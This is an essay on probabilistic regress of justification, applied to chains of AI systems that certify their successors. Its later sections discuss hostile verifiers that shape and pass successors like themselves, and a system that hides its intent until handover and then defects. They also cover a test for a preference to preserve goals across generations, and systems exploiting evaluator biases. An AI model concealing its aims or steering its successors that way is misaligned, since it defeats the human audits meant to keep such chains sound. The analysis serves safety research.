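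An endless regress seemed hopeless partly because much of the older discussion tacitly treated justification as entailment. Atkinson and Peijnenburg compare such a regress to taking a cheque to a bank teller who hands over another cheque, to be taken to another teller, and so on, with no one ever paying out in gold. If each reason guarantees the next claim and nothing else is known, the justification depends entirely on what is at the far end, and an endless chain has no far end. If reasons only make claims more probable, each link makes its own contribution, which is the chance that the claim is true even though its reason is false.

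If β is zero at every link and α is constant, every term of the series is zero, leaving only the remainder, αⁿ times the probability of the ground. For any α below one, this remainder shrinks to zero as n grows, which agrees with the formula, since 0/(1 − α) is zero. Lewis's conclusion therefore holds in this special case, although the formula refutes it as a general claim.

### Cutting the chain at a chosen precision

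Nobody can list infinitely many reasons, and Peijnenburg and Atkinson remark that most of us lose track after three or four. They argue that fading makes this less of a handicap than it seems. Suppose someone follows a chain for a few links and knows the conditional probabilities so far, but not the probability of the last claim. They can calculate the target's probability twice, first assuming the last claim is true and then assuming it is false. The true value must lie between the two results.

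Each further link narrows this interval. The claim that used to be last now has a reason of its own, so its probability must lie between the new link's α and β instead of anywhere from 0 to 1. The new interval for the target therefore falls inside the old one, and its width is the product of the differences between α and β for all the links. The two right-hand columns of the table give the colony's interval at each length, which runs from 0.02 to 0.99 after one link and from 0.635 to 0.683 after a hundred.

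One can therefore stop once the estimate is precise enough for the purpose. In Peijnenburg and Atkinson's illustration, the two results are 0.65 and 0.67. The best estimate is then 0.66, which is off by at most 0.01. Anyone satisfied with that margin can ignore the rest of the chain, without knowing how probable the last claim is, how long the chain continues, or whether it ends.

Klein and Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher who wrote a book on infinite regresses, also let people stop, but at a reason that is plain enough in the context to make further questions pointless. Peijnenburg and Atkinson think the stopping point should depend on how much a reason could change the probability of the target, not on how plain the reason is. A highly doubtful claim may therefore be a good place to stop if it is far enough from the target, and an obvious one may be a bad place if it is near and its truth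 has not been settled.

The number of reasons this takes depends on the links. To confine the target probability to an interval no wider than 0.02, Maurice needs five links and the bacteriologist needs 129. With only three, Maurice can place the probability between 0.78 and 0.844, while the bacteriologist knows only that it is between 0.06 and 0.97. So the method helps finite minds most when each reason makes a modest difference. When reasons are strong, meaning that a claim is likely if its reason is true and unlikely if it is false, three or four steps settle very little, and it is still worth asking what grounds the chain.

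The interval allows for complete ignorance about the last claim, but it takes the conditional probabilities as given. If the bacteriologist had measured a β of 0.02 when the true figure was 0.01, the true long-run value would be 1/2, not 2/3, and following the chain for another thousand links would only bring the estimate closer to the wrong value.

### Herzberg's question about consistency

So far the argument shows only that if an endless sequence of claims has these conditional probabilities, then the target claim has the calculated probability. It does not show that such a sequence is possible. We can derive results even about an impossible object, and a foundationalist might suspect that an endless regress of probabilities is one.

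An anonymous reviewer of *Probabilistic justification and the regress problem* (2009) accepted the calculation that leads to 1/2 but observed, as a possible reply, that the paper had not proved that any probability space contained events with those conditional probabilities. (A probability space is a set of possibilities together with a consistent assignment of probabilities to them.) *The Consistency of Probabilistic Regresses* (Herzberg 2010) made the same point in the same journal, noting that there was as yet no criterion for when an infinite probabilistic regress is consistent, so foundationalists might still question even a regress whose value could be worked out explicitly.

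Some regresses fail the test. In an endless chain with an α of 0.99 and a β of exactly zero, each claim would have to be more probable than the one it supports by a factor of 1/0.99. Far enough back, the probabilities would exceed one unless they were all zero. If they were all zero, α, the probability of a claim given that the reason for it is true, would be zero divided by zero. On the ordinary definition of conditional probability, then, no such endless chain exists. Zero is still correct as the limit that longer and longer finite chains approach. A chain of entailments with a constant β above zero fails in the same way, because every claim in it would have to be certain, and β would then be conditional on an event with probability zero.

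In the same paper, Herzberg also proved that such regresses are consistent. He used nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics that works with infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. In *The Consistency of Probabilistic Regresses* (2013), he gave a second proof using the more familiar Daniell–Kolmogorov theorem. According to that theorem, if one assigns probabilities to every finite part of an infinite sequence, and the assignments agree wherever the parts overlap, then there is a single probability distribution for the whole sequence.

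In the bacteria example, we can describe the last ten generations by giving the earliest ancestor among them a 2/3 probability of being mutated, and each daughter the usual probability of 0.99 if her mother is mutated and 0.02 if not. Gains and losses of the mutation balance at 2/3, so every later generation also has a 2/3 probability of being mutated. If we describe the last eleven generations in the same way, the tenth ancestor back again has a probability of 2/3, so the probabilities for the ten shared generations are unchanged. The same holds for any finite number of generations. Because all these finite descriptions agree, the theorem gives one distribution for a line of mothers with no beginning.

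Herzberg classed Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples as a special kind of regress, which he called solvable, and suggested that this notion might help the foundationalist. In their reply, Atkinson and Peijnenburg doubted that it would, and they objected to this suggestion more than to his demand for consistency. The reply also contains their proof that the series always converges. In *The dialectics of infinitism and coherentism*, Herzberg (2014) later treated the charge that infinite regresses are probabilistically inconsistent as refuted, and recommended abandoning the strong versions of both foundationalism and infinitism in favour of a mixture of infinitism and coherentism.

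Atkinson and Peijnenburg give a physical model of an endless chain. A lamp is either on or off at each of an endless series of times, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one spin of a fair roulette wheel with seven numbers determines its state at every time. The lamp is on only at even times if the wheel stops at 1 or 2, only at odd times if it stops at 3 or 4, always if it stops at 5, and never if it stops at 6 or 7. The probability that the lamp is on at time 0 is 3/7, since it is on for 1, 2 and 5. Counting the numbers gives an α of 1/3 and a β of 1/2 between any two neighbouring times, and with these values the formula for an endless chain also gives 3/7.

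Under these rules, the lamp being on at one time makes it less likely to have been on at the time before, so this is not yet a chain of support. It becomes one if we change the rules slightly, so that the lamp is on only at even times for the number 1, only at odd times for 2, always for 3, 4 and 5, and never for 6 and 7. Now α is 3/4 and β is 1/3. Each claim in the endless series makes its neighbour more probable, and both the formula and a count of the numbers on the wheel give the target a probability of 4/7.

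## Whether a calculated probability amounts to justification

Critics of Peijnenburg and Atkinson generally accept their mathematics but dispute whether calculating a probability for the target proposition of an endless chain gives someone any justification for believing it. The dispute matters to any developer who has reliability figures for AI verifiers but cannot follow the verifiers' reasons.

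### Endless reasons and finite minds

Aristotle objected that nobody could get through an endless series of reasons. The philosopher Scott Aikin distinguishes the objection that there may be too many reasons for a finite mind from the objection that a single reason may be too complicated for it. Even the first objection is less obvious than it looks. Atkinson and Peijnenburg quote Michael Bergmann, who finds it clear that nobody has an infinite number of beliefs, each based on another, but also Richard Fumerton, a foundationalist, who sees nothing absurd in having infinitely many justified beliefs.

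Klein thinks the objection rests on what he calls the Completion Requirement, that a belief is justified only if the person has finished reasoning their way to it. He rejects this as too demanding because he regards all justification as provisional and open to improvement. In his account, a claim is justified for a person (propositional justification) if an endless, non-repeating series of reasons for it is available to them. The person's belief in the claim is justified (doxastic justification) if they have traced those reasons far enough for their situation. The man worried about a snake might reasonably stop at the police message, as long as further reasons are available to support it. Klein says people stop because they get tired, have to eat, have satisfied the enquirers, or die.

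*Propositional Justification and Infinitism* (2017) treats infinitism as essentially a theory about claims, and holds that no such theory implies an account of when a person's belief is justified. Klein links the two through the notion of an available reason, which he explains in terms of dispositions, such as a disposition to cite the reason. Podlaskowski and Smith object that the person would need to be disposed to take up infinitely many reasons in the right order, and that nobody with limited abilities and a limited lifespan has such a disposition. John Turri has argued that people do have it, and Podlaskowski and Smith have replied to him.

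Bergmann poses a dilemma for Klein. Suppose a belief can be justified only by resting on another belief. If that other belief must be justified too, a person needs infinitely many beliefs, which Bergmann thinks nobody has, so no belief is ever justified. If it need not be justified, an unjustified belief can justify another. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that when a chain is long enough, it hardly matters whether the last belief in it is justified, because its influence on the first has faded.

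They answer the finite minds objection in the same way, by treating justification as a trade-off. Someone who can keep only a few reasons in mind must accept a wider interval for the target's probability.

If AI verifiers are mainly responsible for keeping their successors sound, each link is strong and that interval will stay wide for many links. For a developer, Aikin's other version of the objection is more worrying than the chain's length, because the reasons behind a single certificate may be too complicated for any person to follow. Length is less of an obstacle because the chain has only as many links as there have been generations, and every claim in it has the same form, that a certain generation is sound.

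### Calculating a probability and having reasons

Peijnenburg and Atkinson say that an endless regress can be completed, in the sense that it gives the target a definite probability. Jeremy Gwiazda objected that they had only computed the limit of a series. Atkinson and Peijnenburg compare his objection to a distinction of Rescher's. A traveller must pass the halfway point of a journey, and before that the quarter point, and so on, but can still arrive. If every journey required a separate, planned journey to its halfway point, nobody could go anywhere. Giving reasons seems to resemble planning journeys, since each reason takes a deliberate act.

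Peijnenburg and Atkinson reply that probability theory relates to reasoning about what is probable much as logic relates to deduction. People often reason without either, but both describe how they ought to reason. They add that nobody has to compute the limit, since a few conditional probabilities are enough to show how much the rest of the chain could matter. This reply is useful, but in making it they concede much of Gwiazda's point, because someone who has gone through a short stretch of the chain and has a proof that the rest makes little difference has still not gone through the rest. Gwiazda's objection does not apply to a chain of AI generations, because such a chain is finite and all its certifications have taken place.

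Podlaskowski and Smith draw a similar contrast. Anyone can say that everything William says is true, which is equivalent to an endless list of his statements with "and that is true" after each, but it does not follow that anyone could recite the list. Carl, the gifted calculator described earlier who cannot grasp some of the reasons, illustrates the same contrast. He has two infinite lists in front of him, one of conditional probabilities and one of reasons, and does not know that they match item for item.

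Podlaskowski and Smith compare Carl's case to a standard objection to reliabilism, which explains justification by the reliability of the process that produces a belief. Suppose someone's hunches are always right, but the person doesn't know this. Many philosophers would hesitate to call such beliefs justified. Podlaskowski and Smith argue that Peijnenburg and Atkinson face the same problem if they drop the requirement that reasons be available, and face the finite minds objection again if they require people actually to hold every reason.

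Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree that Carl is not justified. They meant only that justification by probabilistic reasons involves some calculation, at least when one reconstructs it carefully, not that calculation is enough. In their view, a person must understand the nearest reasons and can ignore those too distant to matter. Podlaskowski and Smith had already considered this suggestion. They say that if distant claims need not be available to a person, those claims are not reasons for that person, who therefore does not have an infinite chain of reasons. They regard the remaining result, that a probability can be settled without a grounding reason, as important but not as a defence of infinitism. They seem to be right, although people can still follow Atkinson and Peijnenburg's advice about when to stop.

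A developer who holds reliability figures for AI verifiers is better placed than Carl in one respect, because the developer knows what the numbers are about. A record such as "verifiers of this type were right in 190 of the 200 cases that people could check" is a reason that anyone can understand. The developer cannot follow the seventh system's argument for approving the eighth, and so cannot claim that system's reasons as their own. But the record is a separate reason, and Carl's case does not show that it justifies nothing.

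Without a record, the developer would be like the person with reliable hunches. The chain might be very reliable, but nobody would have grounds to think so. The word "sound" also raises a difficulty, because a sound generation must be able to judge its successor, and people may eventually be unable to say what a mistaken judgement would look like. A developer who called such a system sound would only partly understand when the word applies, which is close to Carl's position.

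### Raised probability and high probability

In *Infinite Epistemic Regress and Internalism* (2014), René van Woudenberg and Ronald Meester identified three assumptions behind the traditional regress problem and argued that Peijnenburg and Atkinson fail to address it because they do not adopt all three. Even if this is right, the proof still answers Lewis, who stated his argument in terms of probability. Atkinson and Peijnenburg do not claim to refute the ancient sceptic. They assume that there is a real world and that facts about it can make claims probable.

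According to the same article, Atkinson and Peijnenburg's notion of making probable has a problem. They accept that justification requires more than probabilistic support. An obvious further requirement is that the target's probability reach some threshold. If α is 0.99, β is 0.04 and the ground has a probability of 0.95, the target's probability is 0.885 with ten claims between it and the ground, but 0.840 with twenty-five. Someone with a threshold of 0.85 would accept the target of the shorter chain and reject that of the longer one.

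Thresholds also lead to trouble when people combine claims. Suppose someone rolls a red die and a blue die, and we learn only that each shows more than 4. The probability that the red die shows 5 rises from 1/6 to 1/2, and so does the probability that the blue die shows 6. The probability that both are true rises from 1/36 to only 1/4. The two dice have nothing to do with each other, so it seems odd that the evidence should justify each claim but not the pair. Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure that avoids this. If A is the evidence and q the claim, the degree of justification is

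J(q, A) = 1 − log P(q|A) / log P(q).

The measure is about 0.61 for each die and also for the pair. It is zero when the evidence makes no difference and one when the evidence makes the claim certain. Atkinson and Peijnenburg regard it as a promising step towards a sufficient condition for justification, but do not claim that it is sufficient.

Shogenji's measure may suit a philosopher who wants to know how well some evidence supports a claim, but it suits a developer less well. The pair of claims about the dice has a degree of justification of 0.61 and is still three times as likely to be false as true. Anyone deciding whether to use the latest AI system needs to know how probable it is that the system is sound, regardless of how much the previous certificate raised that probability.

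### What the two thirds rests on

*A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* raises a different objection, about what a belief in the calculated probability is based on. In the example of the bacteria with no first mother, a bacteriologist who knows the two conditional probabilities can deduce 2/3 in a few lines. Her conclusion is justified if her belief in those probabilities is justified. She never relies on the claim that the mother or grandmother was mutated, so the endless chain does not justify anything in her reasoning.

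The chain itself can justify the belief only if someone reasons along it. In the first of two ways the paper considers, a person believes that the bacterium is mutated because its mother was, that its mother was because its grandmother was, and so on without end. Each belief depends on the next for its justification. The conditional probabilities entail the figure of 2/3, but this person bases no belief on that entailment. An entailment is not enough by itself, or else anyone who happened to believe a logical truth would be justified in believing it.

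Another person tries to establish the figure of 2/3 by repeatedly applying the law of total probability. However many steps they take, the argument still depends on the assumption, in effect, that the earliest ancestor reached also has a probability of 2/3 of being mutated. The assumption becomes less risky with each step, because the formula brings the result closer to 2/3 whatever that ancestor's probability is. But if the assumption ever becomes safe enough to accept, the steps taken so far already justify the conclusion, and the rest of the endless series is unnecessary.

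A foundationalist can therefore accept the result, because the conditional probabilities may rest on basic beliefs, such as beliefs about what the bacteriologist observed in her laboratory. Atkinson and Peijnenburg discuss a similar complaint in their book, that they have exchanged one basic belief at the start of the chain for infinitely many conditional probabilities. They answer that a traditional basic belief is that something is true or probable, while a conditional probability is only about what to expect if something else is true. They do not object to a foundationalism that gives conditional probabilities this role. The examples still refute Lewis, but they do not show that an endless series of reasons can justify a belief.

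The objection about the source of the justification applies fully to AI verifiers. If a developer calculates that the latest system is sound with probability 0.8, the justification for this figure is whatever justifies the values of α and β. Once the first system's influence has faded, the calculation depends almost entirely on these conditional probabilities, which someone has to know.

### How anyone knows the conditional probabilities

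In his review of *Fading Foundations*, William Roche praises the book but clarifies that it shows how to use justification one already has to get more, and does not try to show how to get any in the first place. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say only briefly that scientists obtain the conditional probabilities by observation and experiment, for example by counting how many daughters of mutated mothers are mutated. Atkinson and Peijnenburg contrast this with a fairy tale in which mothers pass on a magical power to turn princes into frogs. The same formula would apply, but the only evidence for the numbers would be the tale itself.

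Atkinson and Peijnenburg also use this account to answer an old argument that endless chains could justify anything. John Post showed that one can easily build an endless chain of entailments for any claim B₀. "B₁ and B₀" entails B₀, "B₂ and B₁ and B₀" entails "B₁ and B₀", and so on. The same method works for the denial of B₀. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that the world determines the numbers in a probabilistic chain, so we can't choose them. This reply works only where someone has measured the numbers. Suppose one developer guesses that α is 0.99 and β is 0.04, and another guesses 0.96 and 0.01. For a long chain, the formula gives a probability of 0.8 that the latest system is sound on the first developer's guesses and 0.2 on the second's. Both calculated correctly, but neither has a justified belief about the system, because their inputs were guesses.

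Rescher doubted that anyone could know conditional probabilities without already knowing unconditional ones, since a conditional probability is by definition a ratio of unconditional probabilities. Atkinson and Peijnenburg point out that philosophers such as Rudolf Carnap and Karl Popper took conditional probabilities as basic. Atkinson and Peijnenburg also never claimed that an endless chain is the only way to find an unconditional probability. This answer is enough for bacteria, because a bacteriologist can test mothers and their daughters directly and count the results.

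Rescher's doubt raises a practical problem for AI verifiers. To estimate α by counting, a developer must identify sound verifiers and then find out how many of their successors were sound. This requires a source of correct answers other than the verifiers themselves, which people may be able to provide only for the early generations. The developer would then have to reuse values from earlier links for later ones, assuming that nothing important had changed. Estimating β is even harder because it requires unsound verifiers whose successors people can check. A developer would not normally let a verifier known to be unsound certify anything, so someone would have to build such verifiers on purpose.

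Fumerton holds that to be justified in believing one thing on the basis of another, a person must be justified in believing the reason and in believing that the reason makes the conclusion probable. The second belief also needs a reason, as does the belief that this reason is a good one, so the regresses multiply. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept that conditional probabilities sometimes need support, and they apply the law of total probability to them. Suppose, with invented figures, that α is 0.95 if the cases used to test the verifiers resemble the real ones and 0.60 if they don't, and that the probability of a resemblance is 0.8. Then α overall is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.2, or 0.88.

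Applying the law repeatedly in this way produces a network with the same mathematical form as a family tree in which each individual has two parents. Under some simplifying assumptions, Atkinson and Peijnenburg prove that the target's probability still settles on a single value and that remote claims still lose their influence. They acknowledge that as the network grows, its conditional probabilities become harder to match to anything people have measured. The fading influence of remote claims also doesn't help with doubts about nearby ones. The value of α depends directly on whether the test cases resemble the real ones, and if a laboratory uses the same cases for every generation, a mistake about them changes α at every link.

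## Applying the formula to generations of AI systems

In a chain of AI generations, α is the probability that the next generation is sound if the present one is, and β is the probability that the next generation is sound if the present one is not. Both cover the whole step between generations, including the successor's training, the tests and the verdict. The values below illustrate how the outcome depends on α and β, and are not estimates for a real system.

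### Four imaginary chains

The table follows four chains whose first system is certainly sound. In the chain with recovery, α is 0.99 and β is 0.02, as in the bacterial colony, so the probability of soundness settles at the same value, 2/3. The chain without recovery has the same α but a β of zero. In the chain with shrinking errors, β is also zero, but the chance of going wrong halves with each generation, from 1 per cent to 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. The audited chain has an α of 0.99 and a β of zero, but outside auditors examine every new system before it certifies anything, and they find and repair one unsound system in five.

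| Chain | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 50 | After 200 | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recovery | 0.990 | 0.912 | 0.739 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Without recovery | 0.990 | 0.904 | 0.605 | 0.134 | 0 |
| Shrinking errors | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Audited | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.962 |

In the audited chain, if a system is sound with probability p, its successor is sound with probability 0.99p before the audit. The auditors then correct a fifth of the unsound cases, which adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.99p). The audit therefore sets β to 0.2 and raises α from 0.99 to 0.992, so the formula gives 0.2/0.208, or about 0.96.

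After ten generations, the four chains' probabilities of being sound are still within 0.08 of one another, so a laboratory could hardly tell from its own record which chain it was in. By generation 69, the chain without recovery is as likely to be unsound as sound, and by generation 200 the four probabilities range from 0.13 to 0.98.

So α matters most in a short chain. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which analyses step-by-step reasoning by language models, derives a simple rule for this case from the usual multiplication of success rates. If each step fails with probability at most ε, a chain of up to δ/ε steps keeps the total probability of error within a tolerance of δ. With a 1 per cent failure rate and a tolerance of 10 per cent, that allows ten generations. The rule treats every failure as final, so β does not appear in it.

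### What the first system is worth

Fading foundations is partly reassuring for AI developers, because a chain that starts with an unsound system can still produce sound ones later. If the first system is unsound, the probability that the audited chain's current system is sound is 0.20 after one generation, 0.87 after ten and 0.96 after fifty. The chain with recovery improves much more slowly, and its probability passes one half only at about the fiftieth generation.

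A careful human check of the first system therefore gives no lasting assurance about its successors. Suppose that months of extra testing raise the probability that the first system is sound from 0.90 to 0.99. In the chain with recovery, this raises the probability that the tenth successor is sound by 0.066, and the hundredth by 0.004. In the audited chain, the gain is already below 0.01 at the tenth successor. The extra testing is worth doing for the first system and its near successors, but it provides almost no evidence about distant ones.

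Neither consequence holds for every chain. If β is zero and there is no audit, an unsound first system has only unsound descendants. If the errors shrink over the generations, the first check keeps nearly all its value, since the same extra testing raises the probability of soundness by 0.088 at every later generation. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this an exceptional chain, in which the ground's influence does not fade as the chain grows.

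How quickly errors shrink matters in theory, but in practice a developer mostly needs to know whether they shrink at all. If the error rate were 1 per cent in the first generation, a half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third, and so on, the probability of soundness would eventually approach zero. But it would still be 0.94 after 200 generations, and it would take about 10³⁰ generations to fall to one half.

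### What makes β large or small

With an α of 0.99, the long-run value is 0.50 for a β of 0.01, 0.83 for a β of 0.05 and 0.95 for a β of 0.20. If β is zero, the long-run value is zero for any α below 1. Raising α from 0.99 to 0.999 then only postpones the point at which the probability of soundness falls to one half, from generation 69 to generation 693. But α still limits the long-run value when β is above zero. If a sound generation fails to produce a sound successor one time in a hundred, no amount of recovery takes the long-run value above 0.99.

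β can be high even when an unsound verifier's verdicts are worthless, because training alone may produce a sound successor. Suppose training yields a sound candidate nine times in ten, and a laboratory keeps training candidates until the verifier passes one. A sound verifier that passes 95 per cent of sound candidates and 10 per cent of unsound ones gives an α of about 0.99. An unsound verifier that is merely careless and passes everything gives a β of 0.90, the rate at which training alone produces sound candidates.

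If a hostile verifier passes 95 per cent of unsound candidates and only 5 per cent of sound ones, β falls to 0.32. If it also influences the training, so that only one candidate in ten is sound, β falls to 0.006. β is therefore near zero when an unsound system both shapes and judges its successor, and knowingly prefers successors like itself. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, the same agents do both.

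Researchers have begun to test models for this preference. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in a model's training data affects its alignment, includes a multiple-choice question about which techniques the model would use on its successor. In one answer, the model accepts that something may not survive in future systems. In the other, it secures "continuity of purpose across AI generations". The researchers also asked their questions with the answers in reverse order, because a model may favour an answer for its position. A model's choice in such a test is weak evidence of what it would do with a real successor, but the question does address the preference, which ordinary tests of helpfulness and honesty may miss.

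An unsound system could also conceal the preference until it mattered. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* imagines a system that intends to work safely for six months and then defect when people make it responsible for creating the next one. The essay suggests that such a thought might be detectable. If it were not, the system would appear sound in every test before the handover, and estimates of α based on those tests would be too high.

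β can be low without any hostile intent. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that an evaluator with a fixed bias distorts the selection of successors, even if its criteria never change. The paper also describes how an inaccurate summary can become the basis of a reusable skill, whose apparent success then reinforces the original error. A verifier that honestly mistakes a fault for a virtue will tend to choose successors with the same fault.

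### Whether near misses correct themselves

Several writers expect β to be well above zero for systems that are only slightly unsound. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* suggests that a capable agent whose goals are close enough to the right ones can work out, or be persuaded, that it needs to learn more about what people value. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar case for corrigible systems, which help people correct them. Such a system may misunderstand its overseer's preferences, but it knows the overseer would want the misunderstanding corrected, so it prefers to build successors that share those preferences more closely.

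*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, which criticises this idea, quotes Christiano's image for it, in which successive systems walk along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam from which they might fall at any moment. Redwood Research has a broader version, the "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation must also be wise and competent enough to make the next one better. The post's author is fairly confident that something like this exists, but is unsure how it works and thinks it may be very hard to get into.

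Christiano's image assumes that the systems don't "jump to a completely different part of the landscape". A model with two kinds of unsound system, slightly flawed and hostile, shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that 1 per cent of the successors of sound systems are slightly flawed, and that half the successors of flawed systems are sound again. If the other half are all flawed, the probability of soundness settles at 0.98. If instead 45 per cent are flawed and 5 per cent are hostile, and hostile systems have only hostile successors, the probability is 0.94 after fifty generations and 0.82 after two hundred, and it falls below one half after about 750.

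So a self-correcting chain can do well for a long time and still have a long-run value of zero. Its β also changes along the chain. Early on, nearly all unsound systems are merely flawed, and half of them have sound successors. Later, most are hostile, and β falls towards zero. A developer who measured β on early, mildly flawed systems would overestimate it for later ones.

### Outside audits

An audit raises β without relying on the goodwill or competence of an unsound system. Finding only one in five unsound systems was enough to keep the audited chain at 0.96. An auditor who misses a fault in one generation can still catch it in the next, and a fault that persists is unlikely to escape many audits in a row.

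If auditors find and repair a fraction r of unsound systems, the probability that a system is sound settles at r/(1 − (1 − r)α) over many generations. With an α of 0.99 and an audit that finds one unsound system in twenty, this probability is 0.84. With an α of 0.90 and an audit that finds one in five, it is 0.71. With an α of 0.90 and an audit that finds only one in twenty, it falls to 0.34. This last case is the most worrying, because a more capable system may be harder both to align and to audit.

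The calculation also assumes that auditors can repair the faults they find and never damage a sound system. Repairing a fault is harder than finding one. If auditors can only tell the laboratory to return to the previous system, going back helps only if that system was sound, and the fault may well have passed through several generations before anyone noticed it.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that wherever errors can compound, a system needs a point at which information tied to the intended goal re-enters. This is a general reason for bringing in information from outside the chain. The evidence comes partly from models trained on the output of earlier models, where quality can collapse over successive rounds. When OPT-125m, a small language model, was trained repeatedly, keeping 10 per cent original data was associated with lower perplexity, meaning better prediction of text. Other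 studies cited in the paper found that performance can still degrade if the training set has a fixed size, and that a mismatch between real and synthetic data can leave a lasting error. These results concern text quality, so they support the audit calculation only by analogy.

Auditors must also choose what to compare each system with. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for safeguarding alignment during self-improvement, measures how far each model has drifted from the initial one, because short-term changes between neighbouring models can mask long-term drift. Every system in a chain could pass a comparison with its predecessor even if the last system is very different from the first. Comparing with the first system also makes the early human checks directly relevant to the latest system, without relying on every link in between. However, the first system may be a poor guide to how a much more capable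 one should behave.

Audits must continue as long as the chain does. If the auditors stop, the probability of soundness again halves every 69 generations. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for populations of AI systems that reproduce and compete. In one of its examples, alignment lowers a system's reproductive success by 5 per cent per AI generation, and fifty AI generations pass in one human generation. Over that time, the abundance of aligned systems relative to self-directed ones falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, of what it was. To preserve alignment, people must keep offering benefits that favour aligned systems, such as restoring them in preference to others. If people learn to do this only late, aligned systems have to recover from a smaller share of the population.

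### What a check on the first system implies for later ones

As the derivation showed, the formula doesn't require distant links to be independent. But a developer who has checked the first system usually wants to know the probability that the tenth is sound, given the result. Calculating this link by link requires a further assumption, the Markov condition. Under this condition, once we know whether the present generation is sound, information about earlier generations doesn't change the probability that the next one is sound.

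This assumption can easily fail. Suppose that half of all laboratories use a good training method, which makes each generation sound with probability 0.9, and the other half use a bad one, which makes each sound with probability 0.3. Each generation inherits only the method from the one before. Across all laboratories, 60 per cent of systems are sound. Of the successors of sound systems, 75 per cent are sound (α), and of the successors of unsound systems, 37.5 per cent are (β). With these values, the formula correctly gives a long-run value of 0.6.

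Suppose a laboratory that doesn't know which method it has checks its first system and finds it sound. If it worked along the chain with α and β, it would conclude that the check no longer matters by the tenth successor, whose probability of soundness would be back to 0.60. The correct probability is 0.75 for both the tenth successor and the hundredth, because the check was evidence about the method, and the method has not changed. If the first system had been unsound, the correct probability would have been 0.375 for every later generation, and the laboratory would have been wrong to conclude that the probability would recover to 0.60.

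Both consequences of fading foundations therefore depend on what causes the failures. If each generation's soundness comes from the previous generation, the first check loses its value as the chain grows. If the failures instead come from something all the generations share, such as a data set, a training method or a mistaken idea about what to test for, the first check and every later one remain informative. In the second case, a laboratory should treat a failure in an early generation as a reason to examine its methods, even if the latest system has passed its tests.

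### Whether α stays constant as capability grows

Each generation in the chain is supposed to be more capable than the last, so it is not obvious why α should stay the same. The case for a steady α is that each verifier faces much the same task. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each system only has to align one slightly more capable than itself. It adds that AI systems might invent new tools for interpreting each other, and might find this easier than people do, since they may "think" in the same language.

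However, equal steps need not be equally difficult. Redwood Research expects that beyond some level, probably not far above what is needed to hand over the work, more capable systems become harder to align, partly because their work is harder to oversee. Its post therefore recommends deferring first to systems only a little above the necessary minimum. The extra effort needed to keep successors trustworthy, which the post calls a tax, could be negligible or ten times the effort spent on capability. The author estimates that, given a good initial system and a lead of about a month, the AIs have perhaps a more than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, but this is a personal judgement with no track record to support it.

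*Some Simple Economics of AGI* builds the decline into its equations by treating alignment as a stock between zero and one that erodes in proportion to the gap between what an AI system can measure and optimise and what people can verify. Deliberate safety research and whatever the AI system inherits from training on human-made data help maintain the stock. But safety research needs the same scarce human ability that developers use to advance capabilities, and training on AI-made data dilutes the inheritance. Under these assumptions, α falls as the gap widens unless safety research keeps pace.

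A modest decline in reliability from one generation to the next matters a good deal. Suppose β is zero and the chance of going wrong starts at 1 per cent but is multiplied by 1.1 with each generation. The probability of soundness is then 0.85 after ten generations and 0.56 after twenty, compared with 0.90 and 0.82 if the chance had stayed at 1 per cent.

The critic of the corrigibility basin has a further reason to expect α to fall unnoticed. Engineers can test a cargo ship on a lake and fix every leak, but a storm at sea after ten years of wear will stress the ship in ways the lake never did. Shipbuilders can prepare for this because they have a theory of waves and materials. On this view, AI developers lack such a theory, and training against a visible fault may teach a system to pass the test without removing the cause. Iteration then quickly removes the detectable problems but does little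 about the rest. Because the most dangerous faults are also the ones that testing can't reveal, one would expect to measure a high α in early generations even if a failure were coming.

The essay concludes that this path to advanced AI is nearly certain to fail, a stronger claim than its argument supports. Its author reached the estimate by imagining flaws that would pass every available test and judging how plausible each one was. The author admits that this method may overestimate the risk. The argument does show how much a developer assumes by reusing an early value of α for generations that people can't check. There is little evidence on whether early values carry over. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites an experiment in which alignment changed over a limited sequence of updates, and treats longer sequences as an open question.

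### Several verifiers and their shared blind spots

A laboratory can have several verifiers examine each generation. If each verifier misses one fault in ten and their misses are independent, three verifiers will all miss the same fault only one time in a thousand. Using several verifiers therefore looks like an easy way to raise α.

Adding verifiers helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose 2 per cent of faults are invisible to all of them, perhaps because they learned to recognise faults from the same data, while each verifier still misses 10 per cent in total. Two verifiers together then miss 2.65 per cent of faults, and three miss 2.05 per cent, about twenty times as many as three independent verifiers would. More verifiers bring the figure closer to 2 per cent but never below it, which is why the overlap between their errors matters more than their number.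 Experiments on how much the errors of real models overlap come later.

Individual scores cannot reveal a shared blind spot, since the two cases above give every verifier the same score. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) make a related point in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Developers judge models that check other models' answers by average performance, which can hide systematic failures, such as a preference for longer answers or for the checking model's own. A system under examination could exploit these failures.

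They propose that a check should count as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a fault, whatever the examined system does. Their example is a conference schedule that has to meet twenty requirements. If an organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails at least one time in twenty. Sixty such checks would miss the conflict less than 5 per cent of the time. Because the choice is random, the schedule's author cannot exploit it. An audit of this kind would be very useful for AI systems, but soundness does not come as a list of requirements with records to check against.

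Zhang and colleagues also show that each extra check gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. If three verifiers must all approve a successor, and each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound ones, the laboratory will turn away about 14 per cent of its sound systems. Under commercial pressure, it might be tempted to overrule the verifiers.

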